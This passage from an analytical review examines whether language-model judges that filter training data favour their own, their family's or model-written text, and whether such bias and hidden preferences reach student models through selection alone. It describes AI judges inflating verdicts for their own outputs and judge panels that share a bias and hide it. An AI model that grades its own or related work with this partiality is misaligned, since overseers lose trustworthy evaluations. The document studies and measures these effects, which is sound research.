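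Each of the 20 models then judged its own answers against equal ones by other models, in both orders. The researchers counted how often it chose its own answer both times, and subtracted a baseline from pairs in which both answers came from other models. In those pairs they named one answer in advance as the target and counted how often the judge chose it both times. The difference is the judge's self-preference:

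$$\beta_i=\rho_i-\rho_i^{\text{null}}$$

| Judge | Own answer chosen in both orders ($\rho_i$) | Baseline ($\rho_i^{\text{null}}$) | Self-preference ($\beta_i$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 74.1% | 43.4% | +30.7 points |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 56.6% | 34.1% | +22.6 points |
| Gemma 3 27B | 56.8% | 41.6% | +15.2 points |
| Grok 4 Fast | 37.3% | 33.7% | +3.5 points |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.7% | 0.7% | −0.1 points |
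| Llama 3.3 70B | 11.9% | 27.1% | −15.1 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.3% | 42.2% | −22.9 points |

Eight judges significantly favoured their own answers, nine significantly favoured other models' answers, and three did neither. The bias averages +1.7 points across all 20 judges, but its average size, ignoring direction, is 11.7 points.

A judge that contradicts itself whenever the order of the answers changes will also have a difference near zero, as Llama 3.2 3B does. Yang and colleagues therefore tested each judge on 100 pairs in which one answer was clearly better, by at least 2.5 points, and treated a judge as competent only if it got at least 80% of them right. Several competent judges still favoured themselves by more than 8 points. The researchers call these "Machiavellian Judges", though the data show only how they voted and not whether they had a strategy.

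They intend the baseline to remove general tastes in style as well as the effects of order, but it corrects for indecision and not for taste. By their definition, each pair of outside answers enters the baseline twice, with each answer as the target once. The judge can consistently choose only one of the two, so the baseline always equals half the share of pairs on which it gives a consistent verdict. A judge that writes in bullet points and likes everybody's bullet points would therefore have a positive $\beta_i$, even if it had no special liking for its own.

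The equal-quality pairs are also only roughly equal. GPT-5's and Gemini's scores for the same answer differed by 0.54 points on average, about twice the gap that the researchers treat as a tie. Three human experts grouped 1,000 of the answers by quality, and their groupings matched the automatic method on 79.8% of pairs, which the researchers had chosen to be difficult. If some "equal" answers by Claude Sonnet 4.5 were slightly worse than their rivals, part of its apparent bias against its own answers would be accurate judgment.

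### A program as referee

A deterministic checker, a program that always gives the same verdict on the same answer, avoids the noise of a panel of models. Guey and Bougault (2026) used one and found no self-preference effect, although their test could not rule out effects smaller than 13 points. Pombal and colleagues also used programs to check the criteria, and found a large effect in several judges on code but little effect on simpler instructions.

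A bias under the 13-point limit can still matter, depending on how a filter uses the judge's verdicts. The earlier bonus of 0.2 standard deviations shifts a judge's choices between equally good answers by only 6 points, but it raised the share of the judge's own texts to 59% when the filter kept the top tenth. A study needs about 540 independent pairs of equal quality to have an 80% chance of detecting a 6-point bias, compared with about 115 for a 13-point bias.

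### One judge at a time

Defenders of the other two views can accept most of these corrections and still object to the conclusion that the problem is small. Individual judges can be strongly biased even when the average across many judges is near zero, and a filter normally uses one judge. Suppose a filter keeps whichever of two equally good answers its judge prefers, and one of them comes from the judge's own model. Assume that the judge is as decisive about its own answers as about others', and that the filter picks at random when the judge contradicts itself. Based on the figures of Yang and colleagues, the judge's own answers would make up about 81% of the kept set if the judge were LongCat-Flash-Chat, and about 27% if it were Claude Sonnet 4.5. These shares average 54%, which is close to an even split, but a developer using either judge would get a heavily skewed set.

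A developer also can't safely assume that a judge's result on one kind of text will hold for another. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to disfavor its own answers to everyday questions, but Pombal and colleagues found that it wrongly passed its own failing code 1.8 times as often as failing code from unrelated models.

A judge's preference for its own answers can change the kept data even when it is earned, meaning that those answers are better. On the maths problems that only one of two models had solved, about 97% of Qwen2.5-72B's votes for itself were correct. A filter that used Qwen to choose between its own solutions and those of weaker models would keep mostly correct solutions, but nearly all of them would be in Qwen's style.

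## Whether judges favour their own model, its family or model-written text in general

The right replacement for a biased judge depends on whose text the judge favours. If it favours only its own writing, any other model can replace it. If it favours its whole family's writing, the replacement must come from an unrelated family. If language models in general like model-written text more than people do, any replacement model will have the same bias.

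If a judge prefers its own text because it recognises it, the preference should not extend to text from other models, even those in its family. If the cause is familiarity, the preference should weaken gradually from the judge's own text to its family's and then to other models', since they all learn from much the same writing. If the judge's text is better, unrelated judges and people should prefer it too.

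### A taste that models share

Laurito and colleagues (*PNAS*, 2025) had five language models choose between a human-written and a model-written description of the same item, using 109 products, 100 research paper abstracts and 250 film plots. The five models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B, Mixtral 8x22B and Qwen2.5 72B) also wrote the model descriptions, and each judged every pair in both orders. For products, they chose GPT-4's description over the human one 77% to 95% of the time, while people chose it 36% of the time. They chose GPT-3.5's descriptions 55% to 76% of the time, while people chose them 29% of the time.

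If a filter kept one description per product, any of these five judges would therefore select mostly GPT-4's text, whereas people would have kept the human version about two-thirds of the time. The short-story judge in the earlier creativity study differed from people in the same way.

These figures leave open whether each model also has an extra liking for its own descriptions. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, tested this by rebuilding the results from the study's public records, which contain 21,828 valid choices. Let $y_{ij}$ be the share of choices in which model $j$, as selector, picked the description by model $i$ over the human one. Żatuchin fitted

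$$y_{ij}=\mu+a_i+b_j+\gamma\,[i=j]+e_{ij}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall average, $a_i$ is how much all selectors favour text from generator $i$, and $b_j$ is how much selector $j$ favours model-written text. The bracket is 1 when a model judges its own text and 0 otherwise, so $\gamma$ is a model's extra preference for its own text, and $e_{ij}$ is noise. In a full grid, $\gamma$ equals the average share where models judge their own text minus the average share elsewhere. On products these averages were 0.788 and 0.775, so $\gamma$ was 0.013.

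To see how easily chance could produce such a premium, Żatuchin tried all 120 ways of assigning each generator an "own" selector and counted those that gave a premium at least as large.

| Items | Own-model premium | 95% interval | Reassignments with an equal or larger premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products | +0.013 | −0.026 to 0.053 | 29 of 120 |
| Paper abstracts | −0.010 | −0.046 to 0.027 | 89 of 120 |
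| Films | +0.054 | −0.013 to 0.121 | 8 of 120 |
| All three | +0.019 | −0.008 to 0.046 | 17 of 120 |

Five generators each described three kinds of item, which gives 15 sets of descriptions. In four sets, the model that wrote the descriptions also chose them more often than any other selector did. Chance alone would give about three such sets.

A regression on the individual choices would have suggested the opposite conclusion, because it gave a premium of 0.135 in log-odds, nearly four times its standard error. But such a regression assumes that the shares in the grid differ from the fitted values only through random sampling, and their variance was about four times as large as sampling would produce. For instance, GPT-3.5 chose GPT-4's film summaries 54% of the time in one run and 70% in another run of the same comparison. More choices by the same few models do not remove this variation,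 so the number of models limits the precision of the estimate.

Żatuchin estimates that the pooled test would detect a bonus of 5 points 97% of the time, but would often miss one below about 3 points. The earlier bonus of 0.2 standard deviations would shift choices like these by about 5 points. A bonus of that size is therefore unlikely, though the study could easily have missed one half as large.

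The evidence is also narrow. All five models date from 2024 or earlier, and only GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 come from the same developer. The selectors always compared a model's text with a person's, whereas a filter also has to compare different models' texts when several generators contribute to a pool. Żatuchin also runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, and says that the answer is relevant to that business. The risk of bias from this interest is limited because the data belong to other researchers and the rebuilt shares match the published ones.

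Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Blinded by Generated Contexts*, found a much larger preference. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two sizes of Llama 2 answered questions using two passages, one retrieved by a search and one written by a model. Each of the four read passages written by all four. Żatuchin applied the same test and found an own-model premium of 0.148, larger than under any other of the 24 possible reassignments. When Żatuchin added a term for family, the estimates were 0.203 for a model's own passages and 0.163 for passages from another model in its family.

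The two studies probably measure different things. In the product study, the human and the model described the same item from the same facts. A passage that a model writes from memory repeats what the model learned in training, so the model may rely on that passage simply because its claims match. This resembles the blind spots described earlier, and a model related to the generator would probably share many of them because it learned from similar data.

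### A preference for relatives

Ansari and colleagues could not separate family preference from self-preference in their medical study, but Awuni and colleagues could, because no judge saw its own answers. Each judge compared answers from every pair of the four families, with each pair shown in both orders.

Awuni and colleagues also show that a judge can seem to favour its own family because that family's answers are strong. This happens when bias is measured as the judge's support for its own family's answers minus its support for other families' answers. That difference equals $\tfrac{4}{3}(b_f+\gamma_{ff})$, where $b_f$ is the general strength of family $f$'s answers and $\gamma_{ff}$ is the extra support they get from their own family's judge. Awuni and colleagues instead compare the support that the *same* answers receive from different judges, so $b_f$ cancels and the difference is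 $\tfrac{4}{3}\gamma_{ff}$.

| Family | Support from its own judge | Average support from the other three judges | Corrected family preference | Uncorrected measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 54.3% | 45.9% | +8.4 points | +5.7 points |
| Qwen 2.5 | 62.0% | 54.4% | +7.6 points | +16.0 points |
| Yi 1.5 | 49.7% | 42.1% | +7.6 points | −0.4 points |
| Llama 3.1 | 54.2% | 50.9% | +3.4 points | +5.6 points |

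Qwen looks strongly biased and Yi looks fair on the uncorrected measure, but after the correction both favour related models by 7.6 points. Almost all of the uncorrected difference arises because Qwen's answers were the best of the four and Yi's were the weakest.

To check whether better answers explained the remaining preference, two graduate-level researchers compared 400 pairs of answers without knowing who had written them. They agreed on 266. On the pairs matched to all four judges, adding the human verdict to the regression barely changed the family effect, which went from 0.370 to 0.382 in log-odds. The human labels were noisy, with a kappa of 0.48, so the regression may not account for small differences in quality. The estimate also depends on which judges are included. Without the Qwen judge, the average preference across families falls from 6.7 to 3.7 points.

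The true preference may be larger, because Awuni and colleagues counted reversed verdicts as ties, which can hide some of it. The average preference was 21 points on the pairs where judges were consistent. But those pairs come disproportionately from Qwen, the most stable judge, so this higher figure is not a corrected estimate of the overall preference.

According to Żatuchin's summary, Philipp and colleagues (2026) had nine judges assess clinical answers by five generators, with physicians as the reference. Judges raised the scores of models from their own family by 6.6 points for GPT and 11.5 points for Gemma. *Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou and colleagues, 2025) also reports family bias after adjusting for answer quality. Żatuchin says its results varied by model and were strongest for a few leading judges.

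*CAREBench* (Krishna-Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2026) tests how safely models respond to requests that could put children at risk. Its evidence on whether judges favour their own family is less clear than it first appears. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 graded responses by five models, including themselves. In a regression on 7,489 verdicts that controlled for how strict each judge was and how often each model's responses failed, the odds of an "unacceptable" verdict were about 30% lower when judge and response came from the same family. A response that other judges would fail 30% of the time would thus fail about 23% of the time with a judge from its own family.

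In this regression, however, the judge from each family was the same model that had written that family's responses. The effect could therefore come from self-preference, family preference or both. The regression also treats each verdict as a separate observation, which is how Żatuchin obtained a misleadingly precise estimate on the product data. Only three judges had a family to favour, so the effect is probably much less certain than its tiny p-value suggests.

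In the product study, Żatuchin did not find that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 favoured each other's text. Their support for each other's text was 2.2 points lower than the rest of the grid predicted, but with only one pair of models from the same family, this estimate is too imprecise to contradict the family effects above.

Family may also be only a rough guide to which models favour one another. Awuni and colleagues cite *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Struber and colleagues, 2025), which found that judges favour models functionally similar to themselves. Two models from different developers can resemble each other more closely than two from the same developer, especially if one learned from text that the other wrote. A developer who chooses a judge only by its maker could therefore still end up with one that closely resembles the model it is judging.

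### How a judge comes to favour another model's student

A judge can favour text by a model it has no family connection with, if that model learned from the judge's own writing. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, call this effect preference leakage, by analogy with data leakage, in which test questions end up in a model's training data. They distinguish three ways in which a judge can be related to the generator that wrote the student's training data:

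- The judge and the generator are the same model.
- One inherits from the other, either by further training of the same model or by learning from text that the other wrote.
- They belong to the same family, such as two versions of GPT.

In the main experiment, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts. The researchers trained one copy of Mistral 7B and one of Qwen 2.5 14B on each set of answers. These student models started from versions that had not yet learned to follow instructions, so they would not already have picked up another generator's habits. The three generators then judged the students by comparing their answers on two benchmarks of open-ended questions, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0.

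Let $\text{WR}(i,j)$ be the percentage of comparisons that student $i$ wins when generator $j$ is the judge, where student $i$ is the one that learned from generator $i$. For two generators $i$ and $j$, the preference leakage score is

$$\text{PLS}(i,j)=\frac12\left[\frac{\text{WR}(i,i)-\text{AVG}(i,j)}{\text{AVG}(i,j)}+\frac{\text{WR}(j,j)-\text{AVG}(j,i)}{\text{AVG}(j,i)}\right],$$

$$\text{AVG}(i,j)=\frac{\text{WR}(i,i)+\text{WR}(i,j)}{2}.$$

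Suppose GPT-4o, as judge, gives its own student 60% of the wins against Gemini's student, while Gemini gives GPT-4o's student only 40%. GPT-4o's student wins 50% on average, so its win rate is 20% higher than average when its own teacher is the judge. The same is true of Gemini's student, so the score is 20%.

The score depends on how evenly matched the students are. If GPT-4o gave its own student 90% of the wins and Gemini gave that student 80%, the judges would differ by only 10 points, but the score would be 19.6%. Gemini's student would average 15% across the two judges, so the 5 points it gains when Gemini judges would count as a rise of a third. When there are no ties, the score is an upper limit on the difference between the two judges in percentage points.

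| Generators, also the judges | Score with Mistral 7B students | Score with Qwen 2.5 14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |

Both high-scoring pairs include Gemini as a judge, while GPT-4o and Llama hardly differ in which student they prefer. The data therefore fit a simpler explanation, that GPT-4o and Llama have similar preferences and Gemini's are different. Li, Sun and colleagues say the bias is present in most pairs of generators, but three generators give only three pairs, which are not independent. There is also no gold label, so the score can show that two judges disagree in favour of their own students but not which judge is wrong.

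The researchers then varied the relation between judge and generator, using only the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini.

| Relation between judge and generator | Average score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Generator was itself a student of the judge, same prompts | 19.3% |
| Generator was itself a student of the judge, new prompts | 22.3% |
| Same family, same series (GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro as judges) | 8.9% |
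| Same family, older series (GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro as judges) | 2.8% |

A judge's preference hardly weakened when its text reached the final student through another student. Using a related model as judge reduced the score by more than half, which supports the view that the preference weakens as the judge becomes less closely related to the model. But the older judges are also weaker, so part of the drop may come from noise. A judge that often chooses at random gives each student about half of the wins, which brings the score close to zero whatever the judge prefers.

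The score rose with the share of the training data that came from the generator, and Li, Sun and colleagues found no threshold below which it disappeared. The score was 23.6% when students learned from the generators' answers, but 5.2% when they learned first from human-written examples and then from the generators' choices between two answers that other models had written. The second test is closer to a filter whose judge wrote none of the data, because a filter also influences a student through its choices.

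Recognition does not seem to explain these preferences. The three judges correctly identified text by their own students only 30% to 53% of the time. A small classifier trained to tell the three students apart was 82.4% accurate, so the text does contain signs of its origin. To identify these signs, the researchers had a Qwen model rewrite the answers to remove one feature at a time. For GPT-4o and Gemini, the leakage score fell from 17.5% to 9.0% without the original style, 9.8% without the formatting and 11.2% without the wording. For Llama and Gemini, it fell from 18.8% to 14.6%, 14.5% and 18.2% respectively. Mathematical questions showed the least leakage, which also suggests that the judges respond to presentation when they have no single right answer to check.

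DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026) looked for the same effects with newer models in *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* and did not find them. They were building a coach for dental hygiene students. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote 4,000 example conversations, and they trained Granite-4.1-8B and Qwen3-8B on 1,000, 2,000 or 3,800 of them. Five judges then scored the trained models' answers to 200 held-out cases on seven measures, such as correctness, safety and relevance.

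Two of the judges were newer and larger Qwen and Granite models, so the researchers first tested whether each favoured the student from its own family. They used Gemma, which is unrelated to both students, as a control. Neither the Qwen nor the Granite judge clearly favoured its relative more than Gemma did on any measure. The only clear difference was that the Qwen judge scored the Qwen student lower on correctness, relative to the Granite student, than Gemma did, by about 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1.

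The second test checked whether Claude Sonnet 5.5's scores rose relative to those of GPT-6.1 Sol as the students learned from more of Claude's examples, as they should if it favours students of Claude. On correctness, the gap between the judges grew by 0.109 for the Qwen student, as predicted, but shrank by 0.053 for the Granite student. No measure showed the predicted change in both students.

This is weaker evidence against leakage than it seems. The students all learned entirely from Claude's text and differed only in the number of examples. If 1,000 examples are enough to teach a student Claude's style, there is no reason to expect the gap to grow with more. A better test would have compared students of Claude with students of another generator, as Li, Sun and colleagues did. The dental judges also scored answers one at a time, and Pombal and colleagues found that self-preference is weaker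 in scores than in comparisons. Many scores were also at the maximum, which left the judges little room to favour any model.

The results suggest that a filter that scores each answer separately on a detailed rubric may show less family preference than one that ranks answers against each other. But most of the estimates have intervals wide enough to include a preference of several points.

### The limit of gold labels from other models

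DeShong and colleagues warn that judges can agree with one another and still share a bias, and no expert graded the dental answers. The same limit applies to most of the measurements in the previous section. Write judge $j$'s score for a text as

$$S_j=Q+T+P_j+\varepsilon_j,$$

where $Q$ is the quality of the text, $T$ is the taste that all the judges share, $P_j$ is judge $j$'s private preference, including any preference for itself or its family, and $\varepsilon_j$ is noise. If the gold label is the average score of a panel of other models, subtracting it from $S_j$ leaves

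$$S_j-\bar S=(P_j-\bar P)+(\varepsilon_j-\bar\varepsilon).$$

Quality cancels out, as it should, but so does any taste the judge shares with the panel. If their taste is the same, the judge will look unbiased however large $T$ is. The DBG score and the comparison of 20 judges on equally good answers both rely on model-generated gold labels, so they measure only private preference. A panel that includes a model from the judge's family can hide part of the judge's preference for that family in the same way.

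In the product study, the rates at which the five models chose GPT-4's descriptions were within 18 percentage points of one another, but each differed from the human rate by at least 41 points. A study that compared one of these models only with the other four would have found at most a modest bias.

A safe medical answer sometimes has to admit that the information is incomplete. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), all four language-model judges were more willing than the stricter of two clinicians to accept an answer as suitably cautious. The sample was only 50 answers, and the clinicians agreed with each other on just 74% of them. But adding more judges from the same population of models would not have corrected a leniency that they all had.

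A panel can also outvote the one judge that is right. In the dental study, GPT-6.1 Sol flagged 39% of the Qwen student's answers as containing invented claims, while the other judges flagged between 4.5% and 20%. Across both students, it raised 39 flags that no other judge confirmed. DeShong and colleagues could not tell whether these were false alarms or errors that the others missed. A majority vote would have rejected all 39 flags. If the other four judges tend to accept fluent, confident text, a majority vote would accept such text even when it contains invented claims.

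Detecting a taste that language models share requires a reference from outside language models. For code, a program can supply it, and for mathematics, a known answer can. Real outcomes can sometimes serve as the reference for texts that no program can check. *LegalOne*, for example, starts from court documents that contain the actual decision. That decision could be used to check whether a generated prediction of the judgment is right, however well the prediction reads, but not whether its reasoning is sound.

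For most other text, the reference has to come from people, whose verdicts are noisy and reflect their own tastes. Still, a shared taste as strong as the one for product descriptions takes few pairs to detect. If people choose the model's text 36% of the time and the judge chooses it 77% of the time, about 25 pairs give an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

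## Whether the bias reaches the model trained on the kept examples

A judge's bias changes which examples developers keep, but the model trained on those examples (the student) may not learn the bias. Two sets of examples that differ slightly in style can produce nearly identical students, and a set that leans towards one style can still teach a student more than unfiltered examples would. Most of the studies described so far examine only the judge's verdicts. To find out whether the bias affects the student, researchers have to train students on the kept examples and test them.

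### An experiment that would settle it

Suppose models A and B, from different developers, each answer the same 10,000 questions, and an answer key shows which answers are correct. Each model then judges all 20,000 answers and keeps the top 20%. Two copies of the same student model train with the same settings, one on each kept set. Apart from chance, the students can differ only because the judges kept different answers.

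But the judges may also differ in skill, so the student trained on the better judge's picks may be more accurate even if neither judge is biased. Comparing the students' style is a cleaner test. Let $u_A$ be the share of the student's test answers that a classifier attributes to model A when the student was trained on judge A's picks, and $u_B$ the share when it was trained on judge B's. If A's answers are better, fair judges will both keep more of them, and $u_A$ and $u_B$ will rise together. If $u_A$ exceeds $u_B$ by more than the difference between two training runs on the same picks, the judges' preferences for their own text have reached the students.

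Applying a random filter to the same pool would show how much filtering helps, and keeping only correct answers would show how much accuracy is lost by using the judges. A second pool with answers by A alone would separate authorship from familiarity, because a uniform bonus for authorship would not change which answers are kept when the share kept is fixed.

A change in style would be much easier to detect than a change in accuracy. With the earlier bonus of 0.2 standard deviations, A's answers would make up about 57% of the set that judge A keeps and 43% of the set that judge B keeps. If each student imitates the mixture it learned from, and the classifier makes no mistakes, about 200 test answers per student would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The same chance of detecting a fall in accuracy from 71% to 70% would require about 33,000 test questions per student. A small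 study could therefore detect a change in style but miss a change in accuracy.

A brief search turned up no published study that does all of this. One obstacle may be that developers discard rejected examples. Bhattacharjee, Sharma and colleagues (2026) designed the toolkit *CuratorKIT* to save every rejected example with the reason for its rejection. With these records, a developer can build the random comparison set afterwards.

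### Filtered data against unfiltered data

There is good evidence that filtering with a judge can help a student model. *From Procedures to Permissions* trained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B to assign subtasks to helper agents and decide which tools and files each helper could use. The researchers trained one version on the records GLM-5.2 accepted and another without the judge's filter. ClawArena-Team, a benchmark for this kind of work, measures how many tasks a model completes and how precisely it limits the helpers' access.

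| Training data | Tasks completed | Precision of tool permissions | Precision of file permissions | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 45.0% | 59.9% | 35.4% | 30.8 |
| Records without the judge's filter | 49.2% | 57.7% | 30.5% | 32.8 |
| Records the judge accepted | 56.6% | 73.3% | 59.5% | 44.6 |

Training raised the overall score by 13.8 points with the judge's filter and by 2 points without it. The introduction describes the set used without the judge as randomly filtered, which suggests that both sets were the same size. Without the judge, the model became less precise about permissions than before training. Two of these measures count the access that the model grants, so a judge's preference for a style of writing is unlikely to have inflated them. The result is therefore stronger evidence than the gains in *FineInstructions*, which were most consistent when another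 language model graded the answers.

But the filter mostly removed clear failures. Besides the wrong results mentioned earlier, these included failure to carry out the procedure (431 records) and access to protected files (129). Some records had several faults. If these faults and unnaturalness were the only reasons for rejection, between 87 and 385 records (2% to 9% of everything generated) failed only for being unnatural. The comparison shows that a judge is much better than no judge, but a less biased judge might have done better.

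A developer can also filter data with a classifier trained to predict a judge's scores. In *Rethinking LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had DeepSeek-V3 score Llama-3-8B-Instruct's answers to maths and science questions from 1 to 5 on each of five aspects, including fluency. DeepSeek-V3 comes from a different developer, so self-preference and family preference shouldn't affect its scores. The researchers then trained small classifiers to predict these scores from the internal states of smaller models. They report that filtering with the classifiers gave measurable gains when they fine-tuned a model on the remaining data. They used DeepSeek-V3's scores as the gold labels, so a classifier that reproduced them perfectly would also reproduce any preference for predictable text.

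### What 91% agreement can hide

The researchers who trained the permission model also tested whether the choice of judge mattered. GLM-5.2 and GPT-6 Sol reached the same decision on 91 of 100 records. The researchers call the judge independent, but GLM-5.2 was their default model at every stage, so it was judging records it had written.

The two judges agreed closely, on 91% of records. If both accept 65% of records, as GLM-5.2 did overall, they would agree on about 55% by chance, so kappa is about 0.80. With 100 records, the true rate of agreement is probably between 84% and 95%.

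But the researchers report only the total number of disagreements, and all nine could be records that GLM-5.2 accepted and GPT-6 Sol rejected. If that were so and GLM-5.2 accepted 65 of the 100 records, an unrelated judge would have discarded about 14% of the kept records. In the scoring model used earlier, a bonus of 0.23 standard deviations for the judge's own text would have this effect, slightly more than the 0.2 in the earlier examples. The real bonus is probably smaller, since some of the disagreements must be noise, but the check can't rule out a bonus of that size.

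Agreement between the judges is even less informative about a preference they share. Suppose each judge scores a text as $Q+bF+\varepsilon$, with the same $b$ but separate noise, and accepts half the pool. If the scores are normally distributed with correlation $\rho$, the judges make the same decision on a fraction $1-\arccos(\rho)/\pi$ of the texts. For 91% agreement, $\rho$ must be about 0.96. The table shows how often each judge would agree with a perfect judge of quality.

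| Shared taste for familiar text | Agreement between the judges | Agreement of each judge with a perfect verdict |
|---|---|---|
| None ($b=0$) | 91% | 94% |
| Moderate ($b=0.5$) | 91% | 84% |
| Strong ($b=1$) | 91% | 74% |

Judges share some biases. In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026), three of the four judges, all except Skywork, had a bias related to response length, so any two of the three could agree because of length alone. According to the paper, a judge's accuracy against human preferences can hide such biases.

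Training another student on the records that GPT-6 Sol would have kept could show whether the nine disagreements matter, but GPT-6 Sol judged only the 100 records in the sample.

### Preferences that pass through selection alone

A few studies have kept the content of the training data neutral and varied only the choice among candidates. Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, come closest to the experiment described above. They had a student model, Qwen 2.5 7B, write five number sequences for each prompt. Another copy of the model, told that it loved a certain animal, acted as judge. They used the judge's internal probabilities to pick its most and least favoured sequence for each prompt. They then trained one copy of the student on the judge's choices and another on the same choices reversed, and asked both to name their favourite animal from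 a list of five.

Some students learned only from the chosen sequences, as they would after a filter. The student trained on the judge's real choices gave the judge's animal a higher probability than the student trained on the reversed choices did on 70% of question wordings for cats, 96% for lions and 84% for pandas. The shift was only about a tenth as large for cats, and a sixth as large for lions, as with a training method that also learns from the rejected sequences. The published margins of error cover variation between question wordings but not between training runs, so differences between runs could explain part of the result.

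The effect also depended on how the judge made its choice. When the judge wrote down which of two sequences it preferred, as judges in real filters usually do, the three figures fell to 0%, 12% and 34%, even with the more effective training method. These are below the 50% expected by chance, so any shift in the students was away from the judge's animal. Magistrali and colleagues got stronger but uneven results with a judge that had learned its preference through training. In every version the researchers introduced the bias on purpose, and a sequence of arbitrary numbers has no correct answer. The study therefore doesn't show how an ordinary judge's preferences affect a student's accuracy.

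Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) kept even the text constant in *Near-Duplicate Image Selection Transfers Preferences in Vision–Language Models*. They made eight nearly identical versions of each of 8,000 photographs with human-written captions, slightly changing the cropping, colour and compression. A group of models acting as curators, a role much like a judge's, kept the version that made the human caption most predictable to them, in effect acting as a perplexity filter. Some curators had previously learned to name the owl as their favourite animal, and others to name eight animals equally often.

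The researchers trained new copies of the original model on the pictures each group had kept. They then asked the copies to choose among the eight animals without showing them a picture. The second column of the table shows how much more probable "owl" became, relative to the other animals, when the curators preferred owls.

| Model | Rise in the relative probability of "owl" | Share of the students' answers that were "owl" (neutral curators) | Share of the students' answers that were "owl" (owl-preferring curators) |
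|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 9% | 5.2% | 6.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 22% | 6.3% | 7.6% |
| Qwen3-VL | 44% | 28.6% | 39.1% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 39% | 2.6% | 3.1% |

Kim and colleagues trained a second group of neutral curators to see how far two students could drift apart by chance. In all four models, the owl effect was at least twice as large as this drift. They also replaced the curators' picks with random picks on the same number of photographs. Students of the owl-preferring curators gave "owl" a higher relative probability than students of random picks in 235 of 240 comparisons. In the two Qwen models, random picks with the same mix of compression levels shifted "owl" by 5% in one and by almost nothing in the other. Compression alone therefore can't explain the result, and the researchers don't know which feature of the pictures does. Curators that preferred camels, oak trees or Ronald Reagan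 moved students towards those answers in most of the models tested.

The effect on actual answers was small except in Qwen3-VL, which already chose the owl often. When the questions didn't list the options, students did not consistently name owls more often. Curators with a weaker preference produced smaller shifts, none of which met the study's criterion for transfer. None of the four combinations in which curator and student started from different models met it either. The researchers did not test biases that arise naturally, such as a preference for predictable text. The study shows that selection alone can transfer a preference, but it doesn't establish how much of a typical judge's preferences would reach the student.

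Selecting among existing texts can also affect several different student models, as *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports for logit-linear selection, a method that chooses preference pairs for a hidden trait. Limiting how far training changes a model may not prevent such effects. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) found that techniques meant to limit these changes often made students pick up hidden preferences more strongly.

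Unlike the traits in these experiments, which a reader can't see in the data, style is visible in every example, so a student can copy it directly. In *Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems* (2025), the researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B on high-scoring answers into which they had inserted biases, and its answers to 92 new questions showed the same biases. Training on ten unaltered answers raised the average score a GPT judge gave the model from 8.06 to about 8.85, and training on 30 or 50 added almost nothing. Such fast learning suggests that the student picked up a manner of answering more than new knowledge. A judge's scores are therefore a poor test of whether a filter has improved a student, since the student may only have learned the style that the judge rewards.

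However, a student model doesn't necessarily become a more biased judge. *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (2025) measured how strongly two Llama models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, preferred their own summaries. Fine-tuning reduced this preference in every case. Human-written examples reduced it most, and examples from several models reduced it slightly more than examples from one. Fine-tuning also reduced the models' preference for model-written summaries over human ones, though the larger model kept most of it. The study compared sources of examples, not a judge's choices among them, but it counts against the idea that training on generated text always makes a model favour its own writing more.

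### Familiar to the judge and familiar to the student

A filter that favours predictable text might even choose better training data. Ren, Wu and Liu (2024), in *I Learn Better If You Speak My Language*, trained two student models, Mistral 7B and Llama 2 13B, on 1,000 answers per task. Mistral solved 43.4% of a set of school maths problems after training on human answers and 59.7% after training on GPT-4's. The model-written answers also had lower perplexity for both students, meaning they were more predictable.

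To test whether predictability was the reason, the researchers had GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet paraphrase their own answers, then sorted the versions into low-perplexity and high-perplexity sets. The table gives each student's accuracy after training on each set, with the low-perplexity result first.

| Author of the answers | Student | School maths (GSM8K) | Algebra (MATH) | Common sense (ECQA) |
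|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Mistral 7B | 60.0% / 54.7% | 30.3% / 23.1% | 72.2% / 70.2% |
| GPT-4 | Llama 2 13B | 42.4% / 38.0% | 15.3% / 13.1% | 65.5% / 65.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Mistral 7B | 58.6% / 49.4% | 27.7% / 21.8% | 71.4% / 70.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Llama 2 13B | 43.3% / 32.6% | 13.7% / 12.1% | 67.8% / 61.9% |

The low-perplexity set did better in all twelve comparisons, by an average of 4.7 points. Ren and colleagues conclude that familiar style makes data easier to learn from. But for Claude's answers, the six low-perplexity results are identical to those for its original, unparaphrased answers. The comparison may therefore be largely between originals and paraphrases, and paraphrasing could have damaged some of the reasoning.

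A second experiment avoids this problem. The student answered each question, and GPT-4 corrected only the mistakes, with as few changes as possible. Mistral learned about as well from these answers as from GPT-4's own, reaching 56.2% on school maths and 31.4% on algebra. The corrected answers were shorter and less detailed but more predictable to Mistral, so their familiarity may have made up for the missing detail.

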